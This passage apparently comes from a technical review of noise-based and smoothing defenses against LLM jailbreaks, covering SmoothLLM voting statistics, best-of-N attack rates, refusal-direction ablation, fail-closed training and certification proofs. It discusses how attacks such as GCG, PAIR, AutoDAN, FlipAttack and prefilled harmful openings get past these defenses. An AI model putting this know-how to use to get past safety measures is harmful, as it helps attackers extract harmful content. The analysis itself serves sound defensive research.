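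$$\Pr(m + \varepsilon > 0) = \Pr(\varepsilon > |m|) = \Pr(\varepsilon < -|m|) \le \tfrac{1}{2}.$$

The last step follows because the two events have equal probability and can't both happen. A vote over many copies therefore gives the same result as no noise, however strong the noise is. This also holds in thousands of dimensions if the boundary between refusing and complying is flat near the prompt, because only the component of the noise perpendicular to the boundary matters, and that component is symmetric too.

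The jailbreak from the table has $m = -0.5$. Under Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 1, the model refuses 31% of the copies, and with a standard deviation of 5 it refuses 46%. It never refuses a majority. The plain request has $m = 2$, and noise with a standard deviation of 1 makes the model comply on 2.3% of the copies. The majority still refuses, but there is a 44% chance that at least one of 25 copies gets a compliant answer. The noise therefore doesn't help the defender here, but it greatly helps an attacker who can try repeatedly.

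A majority vote therefore protects only if the attack is more fragile than the refusal. The noise may weaken the push more than the signal, as in the second row of the table. Or the boundary may curve tightly around the attacked prompt, leaving it in a thin pocket of compliance that most random steps would exit. Prompts with GCG suffixes plausibly sit in such pockets. Plain requests may also have thin pockets of compliance nearby. Random noise would rarely land in one, so a majority vote would still refuse, but an attacker who needs only one compliant answer could succeed.

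A defender can avoid the symmetry by dropping the majority rule. If the system refuses whenever at least one of ten noisy copies gets a refusal, then with a standard deviation of 1 it stops the earlier jailbreak 97.5% of the time. But a harmless request with no signal and no push has $m = -1$, so the model refuses 16% of its noisy copies, and the system refuses the request 82% of the time. Erase-and-Check, which also refuses on a single warning, had a similar problem and halved Vicuna's score on harmless instructions.

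### Smoothing against jailbreaks with no fragile part

Pratap and colleagues tested defenses against attacks that aren't fragile. They collected 100 semantic jailbreaks from more than 40 public sources, including Reddit, GitHub and Discord, and added some of their own. Each prompt is a single message, averaging about 400 tokens, and none was adapted to a defense. They ran the prompts on six open models with 14 to 35 billion parameters, using Ollama's default settings. Llama Guard 3 judged the answers, and three people checked a subset. The audit covers six defenses and 13,800 records, of which 600 come from SmoothLLM and 600 from the undefended models.

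SmoothLLM used ten copies with 10% of the characters swapped. The two other defenses that vote over altered prompts used seven copies each. Their attack success rates were:

| Model | No defense | SmoothLLM | Semantic Smoothing | Self-denoising |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 4 31B | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| DeepSeek-R1 32B | 0% | 4% | 1.5% | 0% |
| Phi-4 14B | 24% | 38% | 32% | 36% |
| Granite 4.1 30B | 56% | 49% | 62.5% | 28% |
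| OLMo 3.1 32B | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Qwen 3.6 35B | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Average | 13.3% | 15.2% | 16.0% | 10.7% |

SmoothLLM made two of the six models less safe, by 4 and 14 points, and one safer, by 7. The other three refused everything with or without it. The choice of model mattered far more than the choice of defense, at least for single-message attacks.

Pratap and colleagues predicted this pattern before looking at the results. A role-play prompt carries its request in its overall meaning, so swapping some characters doesn't break it. Each noisy copy gets roughly the answer the original would have gotten, so adding copies doesn't help, which explains why SmoothLLM did so little. They suggest that the rise on Phi-4 happened because typos make the prompt less like the text used in refusal training. A strongly trained model still refuses, but a borderline one may not. In the signal-and-push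 model, a signal of 3.5 and a push of 2.4 lead to a refusal, but if the noise removes 10% of the signal and none of the push, the difference falls from 1.1 to 0.75 and the model complies.

Typos may weaken the refusal more than the role-play. Larsen found that models decided more consistently on prompts with obviously harmful words such as "bomb" or "hack", although the correlation was weak (0.18). Refusal may therefore depend partly on a few such words, and swapping 10% of the characters damages a given four-letter word in about a third of the copies. A role-play of several hundred words repeats its premise many times, so typos should damage its meaning much less.

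However, because SmoothLLM takes a vote, a refusal that fails only occasionally can't raise its attack success rate. With ten copies, and ties counted as refusals, at least six have to comply. If the typos caused the whole rise, they must have made Phi-4 usually comply with at least 14 prompts it had refused. This is a much stronger effect than the occasional failures in most experiments with random typos.

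How fragile an attack is also depends on the model. Self-denoising masks 30% of the words in a prompt and has the model fill them in. On the same prompts, this halved the attack success rate on Granite, which is very unlikely to be chance. It also raised the rate on Phi-4 by 12 points, though that could be chance. Pratap and colleagues think the masking sometimes removed enough of the role-play to weaken the attack on Granite. They also point out that a model restoring a fluent text from the remaining 70% will tend to rebuild the role-play.

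### Could chance explain the rise on Phi-4?

The reported test gives $p \approx 0.03$ for the rise from 24 to 38 successes, with a 95% interval of about 1 to 27 points. Pratap and colleagues compared 30 combinations of model and defense and didn't correct for multiple comparisons. If no defense had any effect and the comparisons were independent, there would be about a 26% chance of at least one result this strong among the ten comparisons on Phi-4 and Granite alone. A standard (Bonferroni) correction for all 30 would require a $p$ below 0.0017, which is too strict because the other four models started at zero and left little room for chance to produce large changes.

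The test also treats the two sets of answers as unrelated, although both come from the same 100 prompts. If 14 prompts went from refusal to compliance and none went the other way, a paired test would give a $p$ of about 0.0001. If 38 went from refusal to compliance and 24 went the other way, $p$ would be about 0.10. The same prompts probably tend to get compliance in both conditions, so a paired test would likely give a $p$ below 0.03. Pratap and colleagues released their records, so others could run this test.

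Another problem is that the undefended model gave one answer per prompt, while SmoothLLM took a vote over ten. Voting changes the success rate even without typos, because it moves each prompt toward its more common outcome. A prompt that works on 75% of tries gets through a ten-copy vote 92% of the time, while one that works on 25% of tries gets through 2% of the time. This vote can multiply the average success rate by at most 1.23, so a true rate of 24% could rise to at most about 30%.

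That leaves eight points, some of which could come from chance in the baseline answers. In Larsen's tests of Llama 3.1 8B at temperature 1, a single answer agreed with the result of repeated sampling 90.3% of the time. At a similar error rate, about ten of the 100 baseline answers would be unrepresentative. These errors would only partly cancel out.

Two of the other defenses in the audit show that the results can change for reasons unrelated to typos. A perplexity filter can block a prompt but doesn't change it, so it can't make a model more compliant. Yet the attack success rate on Gemma was 0% without a defense and 5% with the filter. On DeepSeek, the rate was 0% without a defense and 11% with Erase-and-Check, which Pratap and colleagues also describe as only a filter. These increases must come from sampling, the judge or some difference between the runs. The 4-point rise on DeepSeek with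 SmoothLLM is therefore hardly evidence of a real effect. The 14-point rise on Phi-4 is larger than these increases, but not by much. The rate on Phi-4 rose with all three voting defenses, which would fit a real effect, but all three were compared with the same baseline, which may have been too low.

Overall, SmoothLLM seems somewhat more likely than not to have made Phi-4 less safe, but probably by less than 14 points. *Semantic Representation Attack against Aligned Large Language Models* (2025) reports another case, in which one fluent attack succeeded 92% of the time without a defense and 96% to 100% of the time with SmoothLLM.

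The evidence that SmoothLLM gives little protection against these prompts is stronger. On Phi-4 and Granite together, successful jailbreaks went from 80 to 87 out of 200, and the 95% interval excludes a reduction of more than about 6 percentage points. SmoothLLM did much better against PAIR, roughly halving its success rate on Vicuna and GPT-4. One possible reason is that PAIR stops at its first success, so many of its prompts may barely work and fail if slightly weakened, whereas jailbreaks shared online have presumably worked many times.

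A better experiment would put the same requests to one model in three forms: plain, with an optimized suffix, and inside a role-play. For each form, it would sample 100 answers to the unedited prompt and one answer to each of 100 edited copies. Comparing the compliance rates of the two sets would separate the effect of the typos from the effect of the vote. The same runs could also measure the signal, which is the refusal–affirmation gap on the plain request, and the push, which is how much the attack lowers that gap. If the defenders' explanation is right, typos should remove a larger share of the push than of the signal when the attack is a suffix. If Pratap and colleagues' diagnosis is right, typos should remove a larger share of the signal than of the push for role-plays on borderline models, and more typos should make the harm worse. Pratap and colleagues haven't tested whether more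 typos do make it worse, which would only require running Phi-4 at several edit rates.

### The same answers under two counting rules

The outcome also depends on how many compliant answers count as a successful attack. Vega and colleagues score attacks with SmoothLLM's voting formula, but require only one to three compliant answers out of 25. They describe plain requests as brittle "in the opposite direction" from jailbreaks, because a random change sometimes turns a refusal into an answer. They also point out that SmoothLLM's evaluation covers only the one answer the system returns, while their attacker reads all 25.

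Suppose that each noisy copy of a plain request leads to compliance with probability 0.05. The chance that at least one of 25 copies does so is

$$1 - 0.95^{25} \approx 72\%.$$

The chance that a majority (13 or more) does so is less than one in ten billion. With the same model and noise, one researcher would correctly report a 72% attack success rate and another would correctly report zero. The first figure applies to someone who sends 25 altered requests to an undefended model and keeps the best answer, and the second to someone who sends one request to a system that votes.

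Vega and colleagues' results therefore don't show that SmoothLLM would make models answer plain requests. One could test this with their data, since each request already has 25 labeled answers, by counting the requests for which at least 13 of the 25 comply and comparing that with how often the model complies with the unedited requests.

The next table shows how a vote over 11 copies changes the odds. The last column is for an attacker who sends the same prompt to the voting system 100 times and gets fresh noise each time.

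| Compliance per copy | At least one of 25 copies | Majority of 11 copies | At least one success in 100 voted queries |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 22% | under 0.0001% | under 0.0001% |
| 5% | 72% | 0.0006% | 0.06% |
| 20% | 99.6% | 1.2% | 69% |
| 40% | over 99.9% | 25% | over 99.9% |
| 60% | over 99.9% | 75% | over 99.9% |

A majority vote nearly eliminates a 5% failure rate but makes a 60% failure rate worse, so the effect of voting depends heavily on what the noise damages.

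The 1.2% success rate per query in the 20% row looks safe on a benchmark that tries each prompt once, but a patient attacker will probably succeed within 100 queries. The vote still helps, since without it the attacker would have nearly the same odds after about five queries. However, the developer has to run the model 1,100 times to answer the attacker's 100 queries. The extra computation is worthwhile if the developer can spot or block someone who sends the same harmful request dozens of times, but rather hard to justify otherwise.

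These figures assume a perfect judge. Robey and colleagues' SmoothLLM returns a random answer from those whose label matches the vote, so a harmful answer that the judge wrongly labels safe can reach the user even when the vote is correct. In Chao and colleagues' comparison, phrase matching missed 16% of jailbreaks. If the judge missed the same share and each copy had a 20% chance of complying, the system would return a harmful answer to about 4% of queries, mostly because of missed jailbreaks rather than lost votes. An attacker who made 100 queries would almost certainly get at least one harmful answer. Using more copies makes lost votes rarer but doesn't reduce the share of jailbreaks the judge misses.

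### Where independence fails

For a single fixed prompt, the arithmetic is sound as long as every copy gets its own noise and its own answer. The copies are then separate draws with the same chance of compliance. It breaks down when a researcher takes an average over many prompts and treats it as if it were the rate for each one. Suppose that the average compliance per copy is 20% and the system votes over 11 copies. The result depends on how the 20% comes about:

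| Compliance per copy for individual requests | Success on the first voted query | Success within 100 voted queries |
|---|---|---|
| 20% for every request | 1.2% | 69% |
| 60% for a third of requests, 0% for the rest | 25% | 33% |
| 100% for a fifth of requests, 0% for the rest | 20% | 20% |

The first system looks by far the safest after one query but is by far the least safe after 100. A test that reports only an average over single copies cannot distinguish these three systems.

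Real requests do vary this much. *Depth, Not Breadth* (2026) reports that some requests succeeded on nearly every try, while a long tail rarely succeeded and many never did in 100 tries. In Pratap and colleagues' test of Semantic Smoothing, the copies of a prompt tended to be all safe or all jailbroken. Larsen found that only 7.9% of prompts on Llama 3.1 were highly unstable, meaning the most common outcome made up 40% to 60% of 20 answers. A vote mostly changes the odds for prompts with mixed outcomes, so if there are few of these, it will help less than the formula predicts from the average.

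Variation between requests also affects the attacker who needs only one success. Feng, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling*, assume that the success rate per try follows a Beta distribution across requests, a flexible family of curves between 0 and 1 with two shape parameters, $u$ and $v$. The share of requests with no success after $N$ tries is then

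$$\frac{\Gamma(u+v)}{\Gamma(v)} \cdot \frac{\Gamma(v+N)}{\Gamma(u+v+N)} \;\approx\; \frac{\Gamma(u+v)}{\Gamma(v)}\,N^{-u},$$

where $\Gamma$ is the gamma function, which extends the factorial to fractions. With $u = 0.4$ and $v = 4$, the values in one of their simulations, the average success rate per try is 9%. If every request had that rate, 25 tries would succeed on 91% of requests and 100 tries on practically all of them. With the Beta distribution, the figures are 56% and 74%.

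The shape of the distribution can matter more than its average. Feng and colleagues found that, against GPT-4.1-mini, random edits did worse on the first try than a more sophisticated attack called ADV-LLM, but overtook it by the 15th. They used 100 tries per request to predict the success rate after 1,000, with an average error of 1.7 points, compared with 12 for a simpler method. However, the Beta distribution doesn't always fit well on its own. Fitting the data in *Depth, Not Breadth* required adding a group of requests that never succeed. On two Qwen models, Biroli found that the Beta method misjudged the share of unanswered requests by a factor of 1.7 to 2 on average at up to 10,000 noisy copies, while the barrier model was off by a factor of about 1.2.

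Independence also fails when an attacker samples several answers to the same noisy copy, because they all share whatever luck that copy had. For $N$ noisy copies with $M$ answers each, Biroli replaces the simple formula with

$$\mathrm{ASR}(N, M) = \Big\langle 1 - \big[\,\langle (1 - p_{b,a})^M \rangle_a\,\big]^N \Big\rangle_b,$$

where the inner average runs over noisy copies $a$ of one request and the outer average over requests $b$. For a request with the average barriers that Biroli fitted to Llama 3.1, 25 fresh copies with one answer each produce at least one success about 86% of the time. A single copy with 25 answers does so only about 36% of the time. For Gemma 2, where the noise matters little, the figures are 71% and 69%. (All of these rates rest on a judge that flagged many harmless answers, so the comparison within each model is more informative than the level.) The same applies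 to a defender. Sampling 11 answers to one noisy copy makes for a worse vote than taking one answer to each of 11 copies, because a single unlucky draw of noise can decide the whole vote.

A real attacker also doesn't have to send the same prompt 100 times. PAIR rewrites its prompt after each failure, which can raise the compliance rate per copy. If that rate rises from 20% to 40%, the chance of success per voted query rises from 1.2% to 25%. The 69% figure for 100 identical queries is therefore too low for an attacker who learns from failures. A developer could try to make repeating a prompt useless by always applying the same noise to it, but the attacker could probably get fresh noise by adding a space.

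To find out how much the counting rule matters in practice, researchers would need results for each request, not only averages. They could draw 200 noisy copies of every request, take one answer to each, and have people check the labels. With 200 answers, a measured compliance rate of 20% would have a standard error of about 3 percentage points. The researchers could apply both counting rules to the same answers, then send each request to the voting system 100 times with fresh noise and compare the number of successes with the number predicted from that request's compliance rate. If the prediction holds for fixed prompts, they could measure how fast an adaptive attacker can raise the rate per copy by letting PAIR attack the same system and recording that rate after every rewrite.

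## How noise strength and training change the model's response

The result of a vote over noisy copies depends heavily on how often the model complies with a single copy. That rate depends on the strength of the noise and on how the model responds to input or activations that look damaged. Developers can change this response through training.

### Stronger noise can look safer

More noise doesn't always produce more harmful answers. Korznikov and colleagues tested random vectors at strengths from $c = 0.25$ to $c = 2$ on one bomb-making request. Llama 3.1 8B reached 18% compliance at $c = 2$, the strongest setting. Falcon 3 7B peaked at 3% at $c = 0.75$, then complied less often because its answers turned into nonsense, which the judge always counts as safe. Llama's general knowledge held up only to about $c = 0.75$ and Falcon's to about $c = 0.5$, so both models had already lost some ability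 at the strengths where they complied most.

To see how much the scoring matters, let $g$ be the share of answers that are coherent and $a$ the share of coherent answers that comply. A judge that counts nonsense as safe reports a success rate of $g\,a$. A phrase matcher that counts any answer without an apology as a success reports $1 - g(1-a)$. With invented numbers:

| | Weak noise | Strong noise |
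|---|---|---|
| Coherent answers ($g$) | 95% | 40% |
| Compliance among coherent answers ($a$) | 3% | 6% |
| Success rate if nonsense counts as safe | 2.9% | 2.4% |
| Success rate if nonsense counts as compliance | 7.9% | 62.4% |

Stronger noise doubles compliance among the coherent answers, but measured harm falls slightly with one judge and rises eightfold with the other. Researchers therefore need to count refusals, harmful answers and incoherent answers separately at each noise strength, much as Ji and colleagues did in their test of SmoothLLM.

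Counting nonsense as safe is reasonable if the only goal is to measure how much harmful text the model produces. But a defense that works by producing nonsense is useless to people with harmless questions. It also doesn't protect against an attacker who controls the noise, because that attacker will choose the strength at which the model complies most often.

Noise in images shows a different pattern. In *Safeguarding Vision-Language Models*, Wang, Zuo and colleagues (2025) tested models that take an image and a text prompt together, adding Gaussian noise only to the image. Their main safety test uses 1,200 text prompts that tend to draw toxic continuations, and an attack succeeds if any toxicity score for the answer exceeds 0.5. The test therefore measures toxic language, which is only loosely related to refusal.

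The supplement to *Safeguarding Vision-Language Models* reports a rate of 34.8% for MiniGPT-4 with a clean image. With noise of standard deviation 15, 30, 50 and 75, on a pixel scale of 0 to 255, the rates were 38.5%, 44.1%, 46.3% and 44.1%. The drop at 75 could easily be chance. In four newer models, including Qwen2.5-VL 7B, the rate was still rising at 70, where it was 3 to 12 points above the rate for clean images. The effect of image noise may level off instead of ending in nonsense because at worst the noise hides the picture, and the model can still read the text.

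### Fail-open and fail-closed models

Coalson and Hong consider refusal in current language models fail-open, meaning that when the refusal mechanism fails, the model complies rather than refusing by default. Models have several internal features related to refusal, but these don't work as backups for one another. When Coalson and Hong removed the single refusal direction from the activations of four models, compliance with plain harmful requests rose from 1–2.5% to 60–92%.

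Their remedy is to train backups. The procedure repeats three steps ten times:

1. Search for a refusal direction in the current model.
2. Delete this direction and all those from earlier rounds, at every layer and token. If the columns of $Q_k$ are perpendicular vectors of length 1 that span the $k$ directions found so far, each activation $h$ becomes
$$h' = h - Q_k Q_k^{\top} h.$$
3. With these directions deleted, train the model to refuse 5,000 harmful prompts. With nothing deleted, also train it to keep its next-token probabilities close to the original model's on 4,700 harmless prompts.

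The third step blocks every known route to refusal, so the model can only learn to refuse by a new one. The second half of that step is meant to stop the model from learning to refuse everything.

The table gives results before and after this training. The jailbreak column is an average over six attacks. Coalson and Hong ran three of them (GCG, AutoDAN and PAIR) directly against the trained models. The last column shows how many of 50 harmless prompts the model answered. These prompts, such as a question about killing a computer process, resemble harmful ones.

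| Model | Compliance with refusal direction deleted | Jailbreak success | Harmless look-alikes answered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 66.5% → 1.5% | 14.2% → 1.0% | 72% → 46% |
| Llama 3 8B | 92.0% → 0% | 10.9% → 0.5% | 98% → 92% |
| Gemma 2 2B | 91.0% → 0% | 40.9% → 1.1% | 98% → 88% |
| Gemma 2 9B | 60.0% → 0% | 47.5% → 4.6% | 100% → 76% |
| Qwen 2.5 14B | not reported | 28.5% → 1.1% | 94% → 96% |

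These are large improvements in safety, but the trained models also refused more harmless prompts. Coalson and Hong report that the trained models complied with 88.5% of harmless prompts on average, but this figure combines the look-alikes with ordinary requests, which the models nearly always answered. On the look-alikes alone, average compliance fell from 92% to 80%.

The best evidence that the backups are real comes from Llama 3, where deleting all ten directions at once raised compliance from 0% to only 1%. Coalson and Hong also trained a version in which each round deleted only the newest direction. That version ended up with several directions that could trigger refusal too, but deleting all ten raised its compliance to 97%. So to withstand the deletion, a model has to be able to refuse without these directions, not just have several of them.

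The GCG jailbreak reduced the activity of each of the first five trained directions by 10% to 15%. The AutoDAN and PAIR jailbreaks reduced it by more than half in two of those directions but by only 25% to 45% in the other three, which apparently left enough activity to produce a refusal. The last five directions showed almost no activity on any prompt, and it isn't clear what they do.

Backup routes to refusal also help against random noise if the noise disables them independently. Suppose noise disables one route in 5% of noisy copies. If a second route fails independently at the same rate, both fail in 0.25% of copies, and an attacker with 25 copies succeeds about 6% of the time instead of 72%. But if a random vector weakens every signal in the activation by the same share, as the rescaling explanation for activation noise suggests, the routes will tend to fail together and a second one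 will help much less.

A model trained to refuse even when a refusal direction is missing can still comply when someone else writes the first few words of its answer. In one test, Coalson and Hong forced the first 5 to 25 tokens of the answer to be the start of a harmful reply. Averaged over the five models, the training reduced the attack's success rate from 49.6% to 21.7%, but on Llama 3, which did best against jailbreaks, the attack still worked 84% to 88% of the time.

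### Does safety training hold up against random edits?

Coalson and Hong also ran Best-of-N, the attack with thousands of random character edits, on two models with five kinds of defensive training. After 7,200 tries per request, the success rates were:

| Training | Llama 2 7B | Gemma 2 2B |
|---|---|---|
| No extra training | 98% | 82% |
| Recovering from a harmful opening ("deeper" tuning) | 58% | 12% |
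| Resisting optimized changes to embeddings | 22% | 48% |
| Resisting optimized changes to activations | 20% | 10% |
| Refusing with one refusal direction deleted at random layers and tokens | 24% | 8% |
| Fail-closed training | 14% | 12% |

All the rates are multiples of 2%, which suggests that the test used about 50 requests, so small differences mean little. But all five methods helped a great deal, and none relied on random typos. So refusal can become more robust to typos even if the model isn't trained on them. The remaining rates of 8% to 58% are too high for a developer who expects attackers to make thousands of attempts.

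Vega and colleagues tested two other defensively trained models with 25 random variants per request. One was a version of Mistral 7B trained with circuit breaking, which makes internal states linked to harmful answers lead to nonsense instead. Circuit breaking made Mistral much safer under random changes. Since the training is meant to produce nonsense in place of harmful answers, a judge should count that nonsense as a success for the defense, but nonsense in reply to a harmless question would be a failure. This is another reason to report incoherent answers separately from other answers, for both harmful and harmless prompts.

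The other model was a version of Zephyr 7B trained against machine-optimized suffixes. It resisted long random suffixes well but was weaker against short ones. It also refused harmless prompts with random suffixes. The model had probably learned, in part, to refuse prompts containing a long odd string, regardless of the request. Short suffixes look less like the strings from training, so they trigger this refusal less reliably.

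Coalson and Hong's models and Zephyr both fail closed. Coalson and Hong's models are supposed to keep recognizing harmful requests when part of the mechanism is gone, whereas Zephyr seems to refuse because the prompt looks damaged. Zephyr's behavior offers protection with few needless refusals if odd strings are rare in ordinary use, but it works badly with a smoothing defense, which puts random characters into every prompt. SmoothLLM's judge gives a refusal and a harmless answer the same label, so the vote wouldn't correct needless refusals. If the model refused 60% of the noisy copies of a harmless question, the user would get a refusal about 60% of the time.

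### Training a model to read prompts with missing words

A developer who plans to add noise can train the model on the same noise. Cheng, Yang and colleagues (2026) did this in *Provable Defense Framework for LLM Jailbreaks via Noise-Augumented Alignment* for a defense that hides random tokens from the model, takes a vote, and comes with a mathematical certificate. The software hides tokens only in the user's text, leaving the developer's instructions and the chat format intact. It hides a token by preventing every later token from using it, so the remaining tokens keep their positions.

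A model without special training does poorly on text with large gaps. Cheng and colleagues therefore fine-tuned Llama 3 8B on prompts with known safety labels, hiding a different random share of the tokens each time. If $\tilde x$ is the prompt with hidden tokens and $y$ is the correct label or refusal, the training minimizes

$$\mathcal{L}(\theta) = \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\,\mathbb{E}_{k}\,\mathbb{E}_{\tilde x}\left[-\log P_\theta(y \mid \tilde x)\right],$$

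where $k$ sets how many tokens stay visible. The aim is a model that can tell from part of a request that the whole request is harmful.

With 70% of the tokens visible, GCG's success fell from 84.2% without the defense to 1.2%. AutoDAN's fell from 72.1% to 1.5%, and that of TAP, a semantic attack related to PAIR, from 68.9% to 0.8%. Hiding more tokens made attacks rarer still but cost a lot of ability:

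| Tokens visible | GCG success | General knowledge (MMLU) |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | not reported | 68.3% |
| 70% | 1.2% | 67.9% |
| 50% | 0.5% | 65.8% |
| 30% | 0.1% | 56.1% |
| 10% | not reported | 34.2% |

MMLU has four options per question, so 34.2% isn't far above the 25% expected from guessing. Reducing visible tokens from 70% to 30% prevents about one more successful attack per hundred but lowers the general knowledge score by 12 points, which isn't worthwhile for most purposes.

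These figures don't show how much the training contributed, because Cheng and colleagues report no run that hides tokens and votes without the special training, nor one that uses the trained model alone. SmoothLLM, which needs no training, already brought GCG's success down to 3.5% in their tests. Their method's main advantage over SmoothLLM is its accuracy on harmless tasks, which they report as 94.1% compared with 74.3%. That may be because hiding tokens garbles a prompt less than swapping characters does.

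Cheng and colleagues' results also need to be read with some caution. They say that the accuracy on harmless tasks comes from MMLU, but the same setting scores 94.1% in one table and 67.9% in another, and the text sometimes quotes figures from the wrong column. The undefended model also looks surprisingly weak. Coalson and Hong measured attack success rates of 17.5% for GCG and 0% for AutoDAN on Llama 3 8B, while Cheng and colleagues report 84.2% and 72.1%. Different requests and judges could explain part of this gap, but probably not all of it. Training on the defense's own noise is a sensible idea, but these results are weak evidence of how well it works.

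### Turning an unfamiliar disturbance into a familiar one

Wang and colleagues provide better evidence on training with noise, though for images. They fine-tuned three vision-language models on 2,000 safety examples and 4,467 ordinary tasks, adding Gaussian noise of varying strength to the training images 70% of the time. They adjusted only the part that processes images in LLaVA and InternVL2, but in MiniGPT-4 they also adjusted the layer that connects this part to the language model. Training took about three hours on a single processor.

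They then tested the models on images with optimized patterns, which an attacker computes to make the model produce toxic text. The last column adds a purifier called DiffPure. It mixes Gaussian noise into the image and then uses a diffusion model, an image generator trained to remove noise, to clean it up again. The table shows the share of toxic answers:

| Model | Clean image | Gaussian noise | Optimized pattern | Optimized pattern, purified |
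|---|---|---|---|---|
| InternVL2 8B, original | 50.5% | 57.2% | 65.0% | 53.1% |
| InternVL2 8B, noise-trained | 29.9% | 34.5% | 70.6% | 33.4% |
| LLaVA 7B, original | 57.7% | 60.1% | 66.0% | 58.5% |
| LLaVA 7B, noise-trained | 43.6% | 42.3% | 62.5% | 43.9% |
| MiniGPT-4 13B, original | 34.8% | 44.1% | 59.4% | 45.5% |
| MiniGPT-4 13B, noise-trained | 16.0% | 16.5% | 53.7% | 13.6% |

Most of the improvement also appears on clean images, so it probably comes from the safety examples. The effect of training with noise should show up in the gap between clean and noisy images, which shrank from 9.3 to 0.5 points on MiniGPT-4, from 6.7 to 4.6 on InternVL2, and from 2.4 to slightly below zero on LLaVA. General ability on clean images hardly changed on MiniGPT-4 and fell by 2.7 to 3.7 points on the other two models.

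Safety training without noise can leave a model more sensitive to it. Wang and colleagues also fine-tuned the models on an older safety dataset, VLGuard, following its original training procedure. On InternVL2, the share of toxic responses fell to 27.7% for clean images, but noise raised it to 39.9%. That gap of 12.2 points is nearly twice the original model's. On the other two models, the gap was about 2 points.

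Training with Gaussian noise gave little protection against optimized patterns. Noise-trained InternVL2 did worse on them than the original model, and the other two models improved by only 4 to 6 points. An optimized pattern is a different kind of disturbance from Gaussian noise, even when it is equally faint. The purifier provides the missing protection by changing the pattern into a kind of disturbance the model was trained on.

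The supplement to *Safeguarding Vision-Language Models* checks this with kurtosis, a measure of how common extreme values are, which is 3 for Gaussian noise. A medium-strength pattern had a kurtosis of about 1.6, and after 50 to 150 purification steps, the remaining disturbance had a kurtosis between 2.9 and 4.1. With 500 or more steps, the purifier began to change what the image showed. The purifier alone left the original models about as toxic as plain noise did, or slightly less, and training alone left them vulnerable to optimized patterns. Using both brought toxicity close to the level for clean images.

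Disrupt-and-Rectify Smoothing does something similar for text, but text is harder to purify. A few purification steps can remove a faint pattern from a picture without changing what it shows, but a faithful rewrite of a prompt tends to keep any role-play in it. An attacker who knows about a purifier can also look for patterns it doesn't remove.

### Why deeper safety tuning may fail against activation noise

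Shahani, Miandoab and Scheutz found that deeper safety fine-tuning gave no extra protection when they added noise to activations. This seems to conflict with the Best-of-N results, where training a model to recover from a harmful opening cut the attack's success rate from 98% to 58% on Llama 2 and from 82% to 12% on Gemma 2 2B. Gu and colleagues also reduced harmful answers by training models against activation noise, by a lot on two models and slightly on a third.

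The timing of the noise could explain the difference. Typos affect only the prompt, so a model that begins a harmful answer because of them can still switch to a refusal, as it was trained to do. Noise in the activations at every token would also disrupt that switch. Gu and colleagues trained their models under activation noise, so those models learned to refuse while it was present. Researchers could test this explanation by adding noise only while a deeply tuned model reads the prompt, and then only while it writes. If the explanation is right, deeper tuning should help much more when the noise is present only during reading.

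Another possibility is that deeper tuning sometimes leaves refusal dependent on a single direction. Coalson and Hong found an example in Gemma 2 9B. FlipAttack, which reverses the order of the words in a request and tells the model how to decode it, succeeded 82% of the time both before and after deeper tuning. The attack reduced activity along the tuned model's refusal direction by 96.4%. Restoring that activity while the model wrote its answer reduced the success rate to zero, whereas adding a random vector of the same length left it at 80%.

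With the refusal direction deleted, the deeply tuned versions of Llama 2, Llama 3 and Gemma 2 2B complied with at most 2% of harmful requests, while the deeply tuned Gemma 2 9B complied with 42.5%. The same tuning evidently produced backups in some models but not in others. If a lack of backups explains Shahani, Miandoab and Scheutz's result, deeper tuning should protect Llama 3 against activation noise considerably better than it protects Gemma 2 9B. If timing explains the result, deeper tuning should give either model little protection as long as the noise continues while the model writes.

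## What the mathematical certificates prove

A certificate is a proof that a decision stays the same for every change to the input up to a stated size, whereas a test covers only the attacks someone has tried. Several jailbreak defenses come with a proof that their designers call a certificate or a guarantee. Most of these proofs are short, and they differ mainly in their assumptions.

### Randomized smoothing for classifiers

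SmoothLLM borrows its idea from image classification, where Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, proved the standard result. The software adds Gaussian noise with standard deviation $\sigma$ to an image many times, has a classifier label each noisy copy, and returns the most common label. Suppose there are two possible labels, and the classifier gives the winning one on a share $p > 1/2$ of all possible noisy copies. Then no change to the image shorter than

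$$R = \sigma\,\Phi^{-1}(p)$$

can change the outcome of the vote. Here $\Phi^{-1}(p)$ is the value that a standard normal variable stays below with probability $p$, and the length of a change is the square root of the sum of its squared pixel changes. For $\sigma = 0.5$ and $p = 0.99$, $\Phi^{-1}(p)$ is 2.33 and the certified radius is 1.16. That is a small change to a photograph. With pixel values between 0 and 1, a change of length 1 could move one value across its full range or a thousand values by about 3% each.

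The proof asks how much damage a change $\delta$ could do in the worst case. Adding $\delta$ to the image shifts the whole cloud of noisy copies by $\delta$. The old and new clouds overlap, so a classifier that gave the winning label on most of the old cloud must still give it on part of the new one. Cohen and colleagues show that the least favorable classifier has a flat boundary perpendicular to $\delta$. For that classifier, the winning share falls to

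$$\Phi\!\left(\Phi^{-1}(p) - \frac{\lVert\delta\rVert}{\sigma}\right),$$

which stays above one half exactly when $\lVert\delta\rVert < \sigma\,\Phi^{-1}(p)$. Every other classifier does at least as well.

This argument assumes nothing about the classifier or the attacker. It needs only the share $p$, which the defender can estimate by running the classifier on noisy copies. But the estimate takes many copies. If the true share is $p$, the chance that $n$ copies all agree is $p^n$, so $n$ unanimous copies prove, at 99.9% confidence, only that $p$ is at least $0.001^{1/n}$:

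| Copies, all in agreement | Share proved | Radius for $\sigma = 0.5$ |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.501 | 0.0015 |
| 100 | 0.933 | 0.75 |
| 1,000 | 0.993 | 1.23 |
| 100,000 | 0.99993 | 1.91 |

Proving a share of 0.99 takes 688 copies that all give the same result. Cohen and colleagues used 100,000 copies of each image, which took 110 seconds per image on ImageNet, a standard test set. Most smoothing defenses for language models use about ten copies, which would prove almost nothing by this method.

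The noise also reduces accuracy. With $\sigma = 0.5$, the ImageNet classifier labeled 57% of images correctly, and for 37% the label was correct and certified up to a radius of 1.

A certificate of this kind proves that small changes to the input won't change the majority answer, whether that answer is refusal or compliance. If the input is a jailbreak that usually works, the majority answer will still be compliance after small changes. A useful safety certificate therefore has to start from the plain harmful request. If the model refuses a large share of that request's noisy copies, the majority answer to every jailbreak within the radius is also refusal. Vega et al. and Korznikov et al. found that noise can make a model answer plain harmful requests, which lowers $p$ and shrinks the radius.

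### SmoothLLM and the k-unstable suffix

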